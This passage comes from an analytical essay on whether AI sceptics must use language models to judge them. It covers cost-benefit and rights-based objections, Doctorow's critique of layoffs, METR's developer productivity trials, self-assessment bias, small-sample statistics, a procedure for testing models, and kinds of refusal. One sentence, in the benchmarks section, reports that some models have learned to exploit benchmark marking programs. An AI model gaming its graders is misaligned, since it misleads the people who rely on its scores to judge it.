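| 1% error rate, with misuse | 5,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 4,000 | −600 |

Without misuse, the tool breaks even at an error rate of about 6.7%. A critic who last tried it when it failed 10% of the time would be wrong to reject the version that fails 1% of the time. But if the better model also enables misuse costing 4,000, an enthusiast who has noticed only the drop in errors would be wrong to accept it. With that much misuse, the tool would only break even if it never made an error, so no reduction in errors could produce a net benefit.

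Using the tool every day would teach someone a lot about p but almost nothing about M, which depends on what other people do with the same model. This is a problem for anyone who treats hands-on experience as the main qualification for judging the tradeoffs.

The total also doesn't show who is harmed. In the last case the company that uses the tool still gains 3,400, while strangers bear the harm of 4,000. Some people would say that the company should compensate them or give up the tool. Others would say that it would have no right to expose strangers to the harm even if the total were positive.

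### Objections that reject the weighing

People who take the second view reject premise 1. They think rights limit what anyone may do to a person, so benefits to others do not justify taking a writer's work or watching a citizen's every move.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) suggests how common this kind of thinking is. The study asked people whether developers should build various AI systems, and sorted their explanations into cost-benefit reasoning and rule-based reasoning. Rule-based reasoning appeared in 30.0% of explanations about an AI elementary school teacher and 22.0% of those about an AI lawyer, the two highest rates. Participants also found these two uses the least acceptable, so Premise 1 seems to describe opponents least well for the uses that people oppose most.

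For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, de Mello and colleagues asked about four applications of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. Someone who objects to how companies obtained their training data should give this answer, because the complaint has nothing to do with benefits. The researchers also found that the same people tended to oppose AI in art, legal tools and romantic companions, but the complaint about training data applies to all of these. Marginal Revolution's summary of the research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), is therefore too quick to conclude that opponents who give several weak reasons are probably feeling rather than thinking.

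Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, grants that ethics needs some rules that ignore consequences, but he worries that such rules give people no way to refute a majority that considers homosexuality an abomination. He overstates the problem, because people can challenge a rule by asking what justifies it, although they can do this only if someone has stated the rule.

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, William Bowman (2026) sympathises with critics of AI but finds their arguments hard to judge because they rarely say what system of ethics they assume. He therefore sets out his own. In his system, enjoyment is good and harm is bad, and people must avoid causing harm but have no duty to cause enjoyment. He also holds that nobody can measure one harm against another, that benefits never justify a harm, and that people are responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

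He then goes through the usual arguments and rejects most of them as reasons never to use a model. The energy argument depends on how efficient the models are. Complaints about low-quality output, or "slop", describe a technical weakness, so they would imply that better models are ethical to use. He doubts that copying necessarily harms anyone, and he blames layoffs on employers. He accepts only the argument that the AI industry is moving power from workers to the owners of capital and harming people as it does so. He concludes that everyone has a duty to deny the industry power, but not a duty to avoid the models. He mostly refuses to pay for them, but he uses some that he gets free through his university because he thinks he must do so to understand them and teach others about them.

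Bowman is right that many of these arguments lack an ethical premise, but objections that depend on what the models can do can still be good ones. They fail as reasons *never* to use a model, which is what he was looking for, but he accepts that poor output can justify keeping models out of particular settings. For example, an objection to an unreliable diagnostic tool is good for as long as the tool is unreliable.

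His own argument about power also depends on technical facts. He says that the only useful models belong to the industry, but concedes that models might conceivably spread power more widely if they ran on cheap devices everyone had. He also argues that a boycott would barely hurt the companies because they are funded by investment and debt. That argument weakens as they earn more from customers. In an addendum, he admits that even unpaid use may help them attract investment.

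If someone refuses to weigh wrongs against benefits, learning what a system can do won't make a wrong acceptable to them, but it can help them tell whether a wrong is taking place. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons separately from opposition based on how the weapons would perform. A person who thinks that machines must never take life-and-death decisions without human control doesn't need to know how accurately a weapon fires, but does need to know whether the officer supposedly in control can understand what the system is doing in time to stop it.

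Capability can also determine whether a harmless option exists. Bowman's rules require people to avoid harm when they can, but give no guidance when every option causes harm. Suppose an AI system finds tumours that a hospital's radiologists miss, and a doctor objects to how the company trained it. If the doctor refuses the system, patients suffer, so Bowman's rules no longer forbid using it. If the system finds nothing that the radiologists miss, no patients suffer from the refusal, and the doctor should refuse. So what the doctor should do can change as models improve, even under an ethic that forbids weighing. Capability would matter less to someone who thinks doing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it.

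### "Useless" and yet a threat to jobs

Enthusiasts often accuse critics of contradicting themselves by calling AI useless while warning that it will take people's jobs. The Philosophical Salon essayist found this contradiction in *The AI Con*. A related dispute began in late 2024, when the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, contrasted the view that AI "is fake and sucks" with evidence that it is real and dangerous. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called this a false dichotomy, since sceptics often document the dangers themselves. Benjamin Riley, in a reply linked in Willison's (2024) *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, counted at least nine groups of sceptics.

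The most useful reply, Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that generative AI is dangerous *because* it does not work as advertised. His example is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported a debate about whether the microphones threatened privacy, which assumed that the system worked. By 2024 the *Times* was reporting an audit that found ShotSpotter wasted police officers' time. Karpf says that cities had spent millions on the system and that police had harassed innocent people because of false alarms. ShotSpotter's errors would have hurt only its investors if nobody had bought it.

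Doctorow applied the same reasoning to jobs in a speech in Seattle on 4 December 2025. According to the University of Washington's abstract, *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), AI cannot do a worker's job, but a salesman can still persuade the employer to replace the worker with AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss who replaces a worker with AI will keep half of the worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company.

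A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine, whereas a centaur is a person assisted by one. Doctorow used radiology to show the difference in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023). A hospital could have radiologists study every X-ray as carefully as before and look again whenever the AI disagreed. That would make radiology more accurate and more expensive. But vendors sell AI as a way to do more with fewer people, which would leave the remaining radiologists checking the AI's work at speed.

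Doctorow's reply removes the contradiction for the same reason the dismissed illustrator's case did. There is also good evidence that employers cut staff before they know whether AI can do the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% reported low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21% reported large ones. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Of those who had tried out AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported cuts. Angelo writes that companies with good returns had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with poor ones.

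These surveys do not show that AI does the work badly. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that layoffs turn employees against AI, and that employees' attitudes are among the best predictors of whether AI makes a firm more productive. The layoffs themselves may therefore cause the poor returns. Some employers also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls "AI washing".

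Doctorow has since offered two explanations for why executives would buy tools that do not work. In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026), he compares AI vendors to Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose consultants timed factory workers' movements a century ago, and argues that bosses will pay for anything that promises control over their staff. In *Why businesses lie about AI* (2026), he relies on Nikhil Suresh, the consultant who answered Ptacek under the name Ludicity. Suresh says that executives risk losing their jobs if they admit that AI has achieved little, and that in a year and a half he has not seen one large company's AI project succeed. His account of the incentives is plausible, but his success rate of zero is not a fair estimate for business in general, because it comes from his own clients and people who chose to confide in him, and Gartner did find companies with high returns.

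Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" is harder to defend than his claim about salesmen. He told Red Pepper that AI tools produce "the statistically average answer". That cannot explain how GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, since there were no correct proofs to average. Pellon (2026) accuses Doctorow of conflating whether AI is a financial bubble with whether it works. Railways, for example, were a bubble and still worked. Pellon also cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 55% on specific tasks. A job involves more than a set of tasks, so Doctorow may still be right about many jobs, but he would need current evidence about each one.

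*Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) treats this question as a distraction, because what a machine does matters far less to Doctorow than whom it serves and whom it is used against. But whether the machine can do the work matters a good deal to a worker who has just lost a job. If it does the work badly, customers will complain and the employer may have to hire people again, especially if the law makes the employer pay for mistakes. If it does the work well, the job is unlikely to come back, and the worker will need help with income or a new occupation. Doctorow's preferred remedy is collective bargaining over how employers use AI, as film studio workers have done. Bargaining could help in either case, but a union would need to know what the machine can do before deciding what to ask for.

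## Whether accurate beliefs require using the models

The strong form of premise 3 holds that people must use the models to have accurate beliefs about them. Most of the evidence concerns programmers, whose work is easier to time than most. It suggests that using a model is a good way to learn only some things about it.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would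 take with and without AI.

The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmers could use AI on each task. On 136 of the 246 tasks, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI. Tasks took about two hours on average. When they used AI, the programmers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

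Before the work, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their estimates were off by 43 percentage points before the work and 39 points after it, so many hours of use had corrected less than a tenth of the error.

The programmers' predictions for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI), so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI helped. Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which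 would be easy to mistake for taking less time.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these results. The programmers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might have saved a lot of time. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, so some critics objected that they lacked skill with it. But those who had used it slowed down about as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The study had so few participants that comparisons between subgroups are weak.

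The trial measured usefulness and is much weaker evidence of whether the programmers knew what Claude could do. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks like these, but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A programmer who correctly believed that Claude could do most of a job could still have been wrong to think that handing it over saved time.

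People judging the models from a distance also got the result wrong. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the outcome. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%, so both groups were further off than the programmers. Only timing the work revealed the mistake. After July 2025, anyone who had read the paper knew more about how AI had affected the 16 programmers' speed than the programmers themselves had known.

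### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it did not trust the results, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

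| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw figures alone are compatible with no effect. But the missing tasks were mostly ones where the programmers expected AI to help most, so the figures understate the real saving. Suppose a programmer has 100 ten-hour tasks, and AI cuts 30 of them to four hours each and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 18% of the total time. If the programmer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 7.5%.

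METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Anyone who cites METR's earlier finding of a 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools is relying on a result that METR considers out of date.

Researchers can't compare work with and without AI when participants refuse to work without it, just as they can't when participants refuse to use it. Refusing to work without AI shows that people value the tools, but it doesn't prove that the tools make them faster, because the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

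METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in a third of the time it would take by hand, when the chart hardly matters to the project and nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

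Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey replied, and they may not be typical. Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025, when the first trial was running, although the trial involved different people doing different work.

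METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that the staff knew about the first trial and adjusted their answers, but it allows that they may have adjusted too much or may do different work. If that explanation is right, reading one good study improved their judgement more than extra hours of practice improved other people's.

### Psychics and slot machines

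Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, makes the broadest argument against learning about models by using them. Bjarnason (2023) suggested that the training behind ChatGPT exploits the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. In his account, raters reward answers that feel accurate, training makes such answers more common, and the company accidentally automates a psychic's act. According to *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*, a forum summary of his later essay, people who judge models by trying them out are misled in the same ways as people who consult tarot readers.

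In *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, Bjarnason compares the models to drugs. Their results are so erratic, and their harms so unevenly spread, that one person can learn almost nothing from their own experience about how the models affect an organisation or a society. He thinks research can't settle the question either, because most studies of software productivity are poor and many amount to marketing. He argues that an investment bubble biases universities and managers as well as companies, that outsiders can't tell how much it has distorted any given paper, and that colleagues can't help because they only half understand the technology. He concludes that it is responsible to wait until the bubble bursts before using the models.

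The comparison with psychics works best when the only check on an answer is whether it feels right to the user, as when someone asks a chatbot about their personality or their marriage. It works less well for code, because flattery can't make a program pass its tests. But the programmers in METR's study had compilers and tests, and still misjudged how long they were taking. The tests could show whether the code worked, but not whether writing it by hand would have been quicker.

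Bjarnason is right that a patient who takes a pill and recovers has learned little about the pill. Doctors deal with that problem by running trials, however, and he distrusts the trials too. This leaves him with no good evidence for his own belief that the benefits are as imaginary as those of homeopathy. METR's record also makes it hard to assume that the bubble distorts every study. METR published a result that AI companies can't have welcomed, and seven months later it told readers that the result had probably stopped being true. (Someone might still decline to use the models because the evidence is uncertain, a reason that *The forms of refusal and the reasons for them* considers.)

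Some evidence suggests that knowing more about AI does not protect people from this kind of mistake. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports on people who used AI to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI raised their scores, but they overestimated how well they had done. People who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, published by the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researcher Welsch says that such literacy may be very technical without helping people work well with AI. The participants were judging their own performance, though, so the study doesn't show that they were wrong about the model's.

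*The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) explains how people who use a model every day could misjudge how much time it saves them, by comparing prompting to playing a slot machine. A gambler forgets the many dollars lost and remembers the one that paid out a thousand. Similarly, a programmer who loses ten minutes to a useless answer thinks nothing of it and tries again. When a prompt finally completes a four-hour job, it feels like magic, and the programmer may not notice that the attempts took six hours in total.

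He sets out the costs in a formula:

Futzing fraction = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time needed to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes to answer, C is the time needed to check the answer, and E is the price of the answer, converted into working time. P is the chance that an answer is good enough to finish the task, and H is the time a person would take unaided. A result above 1 means that using the model takes more time than it saves, with the price counted as time.

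In Lefkowitz's example, a task would take a person 45 minutes. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, getting the answer takes one and checking it takes five, and the price is negligible. If half the answers are good enough, the fraction is 0.49, so the model cuts the time by about half. If only one in five is good enough, the fraction is 1.22, so the work takes 22% longer. Lefkowitz argues that users underestimate the checking time and overestimate the share of good answers. A programmer who remembers half the answers as good, when only one in five was, would sincerely report having saved half the time even though the work took longer.

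The formula assumes that each new attempt takes the programmer as much time as the first, and that the programmer never gives up. When an agent runs its own tests, failed attempts take much less human time. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the burden on other people unless someone adds it to C. Lefkowitz describes a junior programmer who believes a wrong answer, builds on it, and later needs a senior colleague's time to fix the resulting problems. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* notes that the research programme DORA linked AI adoption both to more software delivered and to less stable software. A programmer who looks only at their own work could easily miss the instability.

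One weakness of the slot machine comparison is that casinos design the machines to make players lose, while it is disputed whether people lose by using a language model. People can also remember a model's failures better than its successes. In Vafa and colleagues' study, wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones did, and Lefkowitz himself has called his analysis of the technology "hopelessly negatively biased". The comparison is therefore a good reason not to rely on memory, but it doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than people remember.

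### "Just use a better model"

In his rules for people who want to argue with him, Glyph forbids telling him to "just" use a better model, a newer version or a different prompting trick. He explains why in an earlier essay. When he got bad results, people told him he should have used a paid model instead of a free one, Claude instead of ChatGPT, or an agent instead of a chatbot. He asks which setup would ever entitle him to a general conclusion. It's a fair question, because if every failure only shows that the tester chose the wrong model, no failure can count against the technology.

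Still, the advice to try another model or setup is often correct. METR's raw figures moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year, and changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC puzzle games. A sceptic who refuses to hear about better models will be wrong about current ones. Enthusiasts could make the advice fair by naming a model and setup and predicting how well it will do before anyone runs the test. If it falls short, they should lower their opinion of the model instead of recommending another.

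Lefkowitz also bars enthusiasts from showing him impressive feats, arguing that a picture of a jackpot doesn't refute the claim that gamblers lose on average. This argument works for productivity but not for capability, because a picture of a jackpot does prove that the machine can pay out. For cyberattacks, whether a model can succeed at all matters more than its average result, since an attacker can keep trying.

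His most useful rule is that anyone who offers an anecdote should explain how they have corrected for the biases that using these tools tends to produce, and should measure what they can. He accepts that a randomised trial may be too expensive and does not demand one.

### How use changed Carlini's mind

Using the models can also correct people who underestimate them. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) looks back at talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, when he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical value. He had expected that a system trained to predict the next token would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He still believed the models were useless through GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which could explain jokes. He now writes that he "was wrong" and has changed his mind.

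Carlini says his view changed because the models became extremely useful in his work. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, he says he had spent at least a few hours a week with them over the previous year, giving them harder and harder tasks, and they kept impressing him. He estimated they made him at least 50% faster at writing code.

Carlini's 50% deserves little weight after METR's trial, because he never timed himself and his estimate is of the same kind as the programmers' 20%. His evidence about capability is much better. He had asked GPT-4 to write the web page for his forecasting game, and the game worked. He is also a security researcher whose job is to find faults in these models, so he knew more than most people about how they fail.

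Carlini's story supports premise 3 less than it seems to, though. He was already studying language models professionally when he was wrong about them, so he had plenty of contact with them. His mistake was mainly about what later models would do, and more hours with GPT-2 couldn't have corrected it. He could correct it only after the models improved and he noticed the improvement. He could notice by using them for his own work, but someone who closely followed the published results between 2021 and 2024 would also have seen that the models had passed the limit he predicted.

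Using a model teaches some things that published results rarely cover. Molly White, who writes critically about the technology industry, tried several models as proofreaders for her newsletter. White reports that Claude found several real mistakes and raised a few false alarms, and that ChatGPT's models were particularly prone to inventing errors. Someone deciding whether to proofread their own newsletter with a model would learn more from an afternoon of similar tests than from a mathematics benchmark. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Carlini said that he had written only about uses he had tried himself, and that he would like people at large companies to do the same instead of speculating about what others might find useful.

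### Why a few tries prove little

Even a person with a perfect memory and no biases would learn little from a handful of attempts. Suppose that one model succeeds at 80% of a certain kind of task and another at 60%. That is a big difference in practice, because the second model fails twice as often. Someone gives each model ten tasks. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes k out of n follows the binomial distribution:

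P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the model's true success rate. The better model has about a 32% chance of looking mediocre, with 7 or fewer successes, and the worse one has about a 17% chance of looking good, with 8 or more. If the tester compares them directly, the worse model ties or wins about 22% of the time.

With 100 tasks each, the two models are much easier to tell apart. The better model has only about a 1% chance of getting 70 or fewer right, and the worse one has between a 1% and 2% chance of getting more than 70 right.

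Most people try a new model far fewer than ten times before they form a view. A model that succeeds 80% of the time fails twice in a row 4% of the time, so if a million people try it twice, about 40,000 will see it fail both times. A similar number will have unusual luck with a bad model, and readers hear more from both groups than from people whose results were ordinary.

Ten attempts at similar tasks usually provide less evidence than ten independent attempts would. A model that misreads one badly formatted spreadsheet will probably misread the next, so ten spreadsheets may provide only as much evidence about office work as two or three independent tests. Someone who uses a model for months gathers a large sample, but usually from a narrow range of tasks, most of which they chose because they expected the model to succeed.

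### Learning without using the models

Someone who never uses a language model can still read about benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Anyone with access can repeat a benchmark, and a good one includes far more tasks than a person would try at home. But METR points out that benchmark results often overstate how well a model will do ordinary work, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark. Han (2026), in *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents*, adds that a score also depends on the numerical precision at which the model runs and on the marking program, which some models have learned to exploit. A reader who knows only the model's name and score may therefore draw the wrong conclusion, although one who knows to look for these details can often find them.

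Developers publish information about their models in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. These can describe tests that outsiders could not run, but the developer decides what to test and what to publish. METR found that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used staff surveys of fewer than 20 people to judge the effect on productivity. A later card, for Claude Mythos, used a Slack poll of 130 people. METR also suspects that employees think about speed when they answer such questions, which would exaggerate the value of the tools.

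Independent testers have less reason to exaggerate a model's abilities, but they usually have less access to it. Some get unusual access, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report (*Basing safety and deployment decisions on measured capabilities* describes the review). Randomised trials are the best guide to what a tool does for its users, but they are also the slowest. By the time Becker and colleagues published theirs, programmers were already moving to newer models and agents. Platformer complained that studies of AI and productivity in general lag behind the tools in this way, though it accepted that some of the gains workers report are probably illusory.

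Users' reports arrive much sooner and cover tasks that nobody has built a benchmark for, but they are also the evidence that METR's work gives most reason to doubt. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. Data on what users did can also mislead. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher studied the Claude Code sessions of seven METR staff and estimated that they finished the tasks they gave it between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher believed that their overall gain was much smaller.

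Many expert users also have a financial interest. Carlini worked at Google DeepMind in 2024, when he described how he used AI, and he published his change of mind a week before he joined Anthropic. He disclosed the move and, later, the money he stood to make. Disclosure helps readers, but they still have to judge how much to discount what he says. A specific report with the evidence attached is easier to trust. Carlini put the models' answers to his own test questions online, so a reader who has never prompted a model can open each answer and see where it went wrong.

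Similarly, Lefkowitz had little experience with the tools, but he read the change history, including the prompts and corrections, of a project in which a self-described AI sceptic had used a model to write login software. Lefkowitz hated what he saw, though he admitted that it was evidence about whether AI coding works and that it made him consider what would follow if it did.

So the strong version of premise 3 is wrong about many questions that matter in public debate. A person can learn from published tests whether models can find security flaws or prove theorems, and using a chatbot to plan meals would teach them nothing more about either. The premise is more plausible when the question is how well a model would handle one's own work, because published tests seldom include that work. Refusing every use is therefore a small handicap in a debate about cyberattacks, but a larger one in a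 decision about one's own office.

Reading published tests takes time and some statistical skill, though, and a reader has to keep up with new results. Someone who read METR's first trial carefully and then stopped would now be worse informed than a careless programmer who has used agents all year. People who rely on published tests also depend on someone else to run the models. Good readers may still be less accurate than good users. Researchers could test this by having both groups forecast how a model will do on the same new tasks and comparing their Brier scores. Neither METR's trial nor Vafa and colleagues' study made that comparison.

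### How to test a model fairly

A person who does want to test a model can avoid most of these errors with a little planning. The steps below draw on METR's trial, Lefkowitz's advice and Carlini's *My benchmark for large language models* (2024).

1. Decide what the test is for. "Can it draft our grant reports?" and "Would it save us time on them?" need different tests, and a model may pass the first and fail the second.

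2. Choose the tasks before seeing any answers. Carlini built nearly 100 tests from his own past requests to models, such as rewriting a piece of Python code to run faster in another language. Developers are less likely to have tuned a model for a private collection like this. But his requests were things he had already thought worth asking a model, so a list of everything one did last month would be fairer.

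3. Settle the setup in advance, and write down the exact model, settings and tools. A sceptic can ask an enthusiast to choose them, which rules out the excuse that it was the wrong model. Carlini deliberately used plain questions with no prompting tricks, because he wanted to know what a lazy user would get. That is a good test of convenience, but a poor one of capability.

4. Write down a probability of success for each task, and the result that would change one's mind. Carlini asks sceptics to name the *smallest* demonstration that would impress them. Enthusiasts should name the failure rate that would disappoint them.

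5. Decide how to mark the answers. Carlini's tests mostly run the code and check what comes out. For a letter or a summary, it's better to have a colleague mark the model's version alongside a person's without knowing which is which.

6. Set a time limit for each task, as Lefkowitz recommends, and count the minutes spent prompting, waiting and checking. To measure time saved, toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use the model, and do the task either way. A home test can reveal only a very large saving. With 246 tasks, METR could say only that AI had slowed its programmers by somewhere between 2% and 39%, and twenty tasks would leave far more doubt.

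7. Look at the accepted work again a few weeks later. The programmer who wrote *Artificial adventures* kept approving a model's code and finding "fresh horrors" in it much later.

People who refuse to use the models can still help test them by choosing the tasks and the marking scheme and leaving the setup and prompting to someone willing. In 2025, Carlini offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could list problems that people find trivial and that models would not solve in the near future. He suggested waiting a year or two before checking, and gave the models a 70% chance of winning.

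## The forms of refusal and the reasons for them

According to premise 4, people who refuse every use of language models lose contact with them. But most of the things people call "refusal" leave a person with some contact, and many people who have never used a model haven't refused to.

### Not using, refusing and opposing

| Form | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Not having tried | Has never used a model and has made no decision about it |
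| Avoiding | Stays away out of worry, habit or lack of time, and might start tomorrow |
| Selective refusal | Declines some uses, models or suppliers and accepts others |
| Blanket refusal | Declines every use, whatever the task or model |
| Boycott | Withholds money or custom to make a company change |
| Conscientious objection | Declines, for moral reasons, something that an employer or teacher expects |
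| Opposition to deployment | Tries to stop an institution or government from putting a model into use |

Some of these forms overlap, since a boycott of one company is also a selective refusal, but knowing that a person practices one tells us little about whether they practice the others. A programmer who works with agents all day may want a law against training more powerful ones, just as a driver may vote for lower speed limits. Bowman's position is close to this. He uses the models his university provides but thinks everyone has a duty to deny the AI industry power.

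For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists about generative AI, which includes image generators as well as language models. One artist who never used it felt neutral about it, while another who strongly disliked it still used it on rare occasions. Someone who refuses to use the models can also keep up with what they do, as Glyph did by reading another programmer's prompts.

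Whether an act is a boycott depends on its purpose. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, quote an illustrator who gave up all of Adobe's software for fear that a client's work would end up as training data. Giving up the software protects the client even if Adobe never notices, but a boycott fails if nobody notices it. Conscientious objection must be directed at somebody, so a novelist who works alone and never opens ChatGPT is not a conscientious objector. People can also refuse to supply the models with training data. Taylor and colleagues describe fan-fiction writers who took down their stories to keep them out of training data, and others who wrote sexually explicit stories to spoil the data.

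*The three realities of AI*, published by Axios in April 2026, divides people into doubters, power users and resisters. Doubters think of AI as glitchy chatbots and don't use its full capabilities. Power users run agents around the clock. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

Naming the resisters was useful because Karpathy's explanation of the gap between users and non-users leaves out people who know what agents can do and still decline to use them. But Axios offers little evidence that resisters understand AI. Its examples include protests against data centres, an Indianapolis legislator's report of gunfire at his home, and a man's arrest for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. These show how strongly some people oppose AI, but not what they know about it. The division also leaves out people who understand the models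 well but use them for only a few things.

Mixing up these forms can affect students. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (Liu and Levy, 2026) proposes a scale of AI literacy for universities that runs from 0 to 4. Stage 0 includes both students who have never had access to a model and students who refuse on ethical grounds. Students who copy a model's answers without checking them are at stage 1, and the paper recommends stages 2 to 3 as the baseline for graduation. It says that stage 0 isn't inherently inferior for every purpose, but a student who had studied how models fail and decided against using them would apparently rank below a classmate who handed in citations the model had invented.

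### What makes a refusal informed

Medical researchers must explain a study's risks before a person agrees to take part, a rule known as informed consent. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016), in *Informed Refusal*, argues that this rule treats information as a step towards saying yes. She uses "informed refusal" to mean giving people the information while expecting that they may well decline.

One of Benjamin's cases comes from an American sickle cell clinic, where a lung specialist recommended an inhaler for a 15-year-old girl. The girl's grandmother decided they would take daily walks instead, and predicted the clinic would credit the inhaler when the girl's breathing improved. The grandmother had also turned down every study the clinic offered, yet she thought it fine to spend taxpayers' money on stem cell research. Benjamin warns against treating refusals like hers as hostility to science.

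Other cases concern groups and governments. Geneticists who sequenced the genomes of San people in southern Africa got consent from individuals but bypassed the councils that represented them. In Britain, the border agency asked some asylum seekers for saliva, hair and nails to test where they came from. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. Geneticists, who knew the most about the technology, gave applicants a further reason to refuse when they objected that the tests couldn't establish nationality.

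Much of this applies to language models. In a clinic, the duty to inform falls on whoever offers the treatment, and patients can refuse a drug without trying it. By the same standard, a company that wants a hospital to adopt its model should supply evidence of what the model does, and a doctor may decline without trying it. The border agency's rule has a parallel in workplaces where employees can refuse to use AI, but not freely. An artist told Jiang and colleagues that a former boss had said "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai".

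Consent is also an issue with training data. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to scientists at Arizona State University in the hope of explaining a deadly rise in diabetes. When they learned that the scientists had used it for other research, they went to the laboratory and took it back. Writers who posted stories for readers and later found that companies had trained models on those stories have a similar complaint, although they can't remove their stories from a finished model.

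The comparison is weaker when refusing affects other people. A patient who declines a drug mostly risks her own health, while a radiologist who declines a useful tool puts patients at risk. The grandmother was deciding for a child, and Benjamin leaves open whether the girl needed the inhaler. Benjamin's concept of informed refusal is mainly about how institutions should treat people who say no, whereas premise 4 is about whether those people have accurate beliefs. For premise 4, a refusal is informed if the person knows what they are refusing and can give reasons. How much they need to know depends on their reasons.

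### The reasons, and what each one requires

| Reason for refusing | Does it require knowing what the models can do? | What else the refuser should know |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in what the companies do | No | What the companies did, and whether using their models helps them |
| Authors' consent | No | How developers got their training data |
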